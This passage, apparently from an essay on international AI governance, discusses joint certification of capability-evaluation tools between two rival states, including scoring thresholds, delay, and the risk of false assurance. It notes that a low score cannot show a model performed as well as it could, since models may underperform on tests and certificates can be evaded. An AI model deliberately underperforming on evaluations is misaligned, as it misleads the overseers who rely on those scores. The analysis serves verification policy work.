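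The states could have prevented both problems in the first stage. If they wanted a model with a true rate of 40% to pass only 5% of the time, they should have set the highest passing score at 374 rather than 399. They should also have limited each model to one evaluation, unless the third laboratory found a fault in the tool. They can adopt both rules for later models, but B has already agreed that a new rule can't cancel an old result.

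### Delay and false assurance

Joint certification could leave both states worse off than having no certificate. The first certification takes most of a year in this example and could easily take longer. By then, A's engineers may have a harness that gets much better performance from the same models. Certification also slows repairs, which is partly why Georgians voted on machines with published flaws.

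False assurance could do more harm than delay would. B's leaders might stop looking for other evidence once they saw a score from a tool their own experts had approved. But the certificate can't show that A has no secret model elsewhere, or that the tested model performed as well as it could. Scher and Thiergart think proving the latter may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. A state that planned to cheat would want its rival to trust a certificate that the cheating state knew how to evade.

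The best answer to the first complaint is that most of the delay comes from approving the tool. After that, the states can test a new model in three weeks and settle a dispute in another 30 days. Without a shared tool, A would still announce a score, and B would have to either believe its rival or assume the worst. B could do its own testing only if A gave it access to the model, and then A would have no reason to trust B's result.

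The danger of false assurance depends on how the states use the score. A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. A certified tool is therefore much better at showing that a model is over the limit than at showing that it is under. The states can reasonably forbid deployment based on a high score alone, but they should treat a low score as one piece of evidence, alongside B's own attempts with other harnesses, records of how the model behaves after deployment, and the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work that Baker and colleagues describe.

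This reply works only if B has those other sources. If A refused to let B's engineers try their own harness, or insisted on keeping the only record of the runs, B would have little protection against a false low score. B would then do better to refuse the certificate, because signing it would make A's figure look more reliable than B had reason to think.
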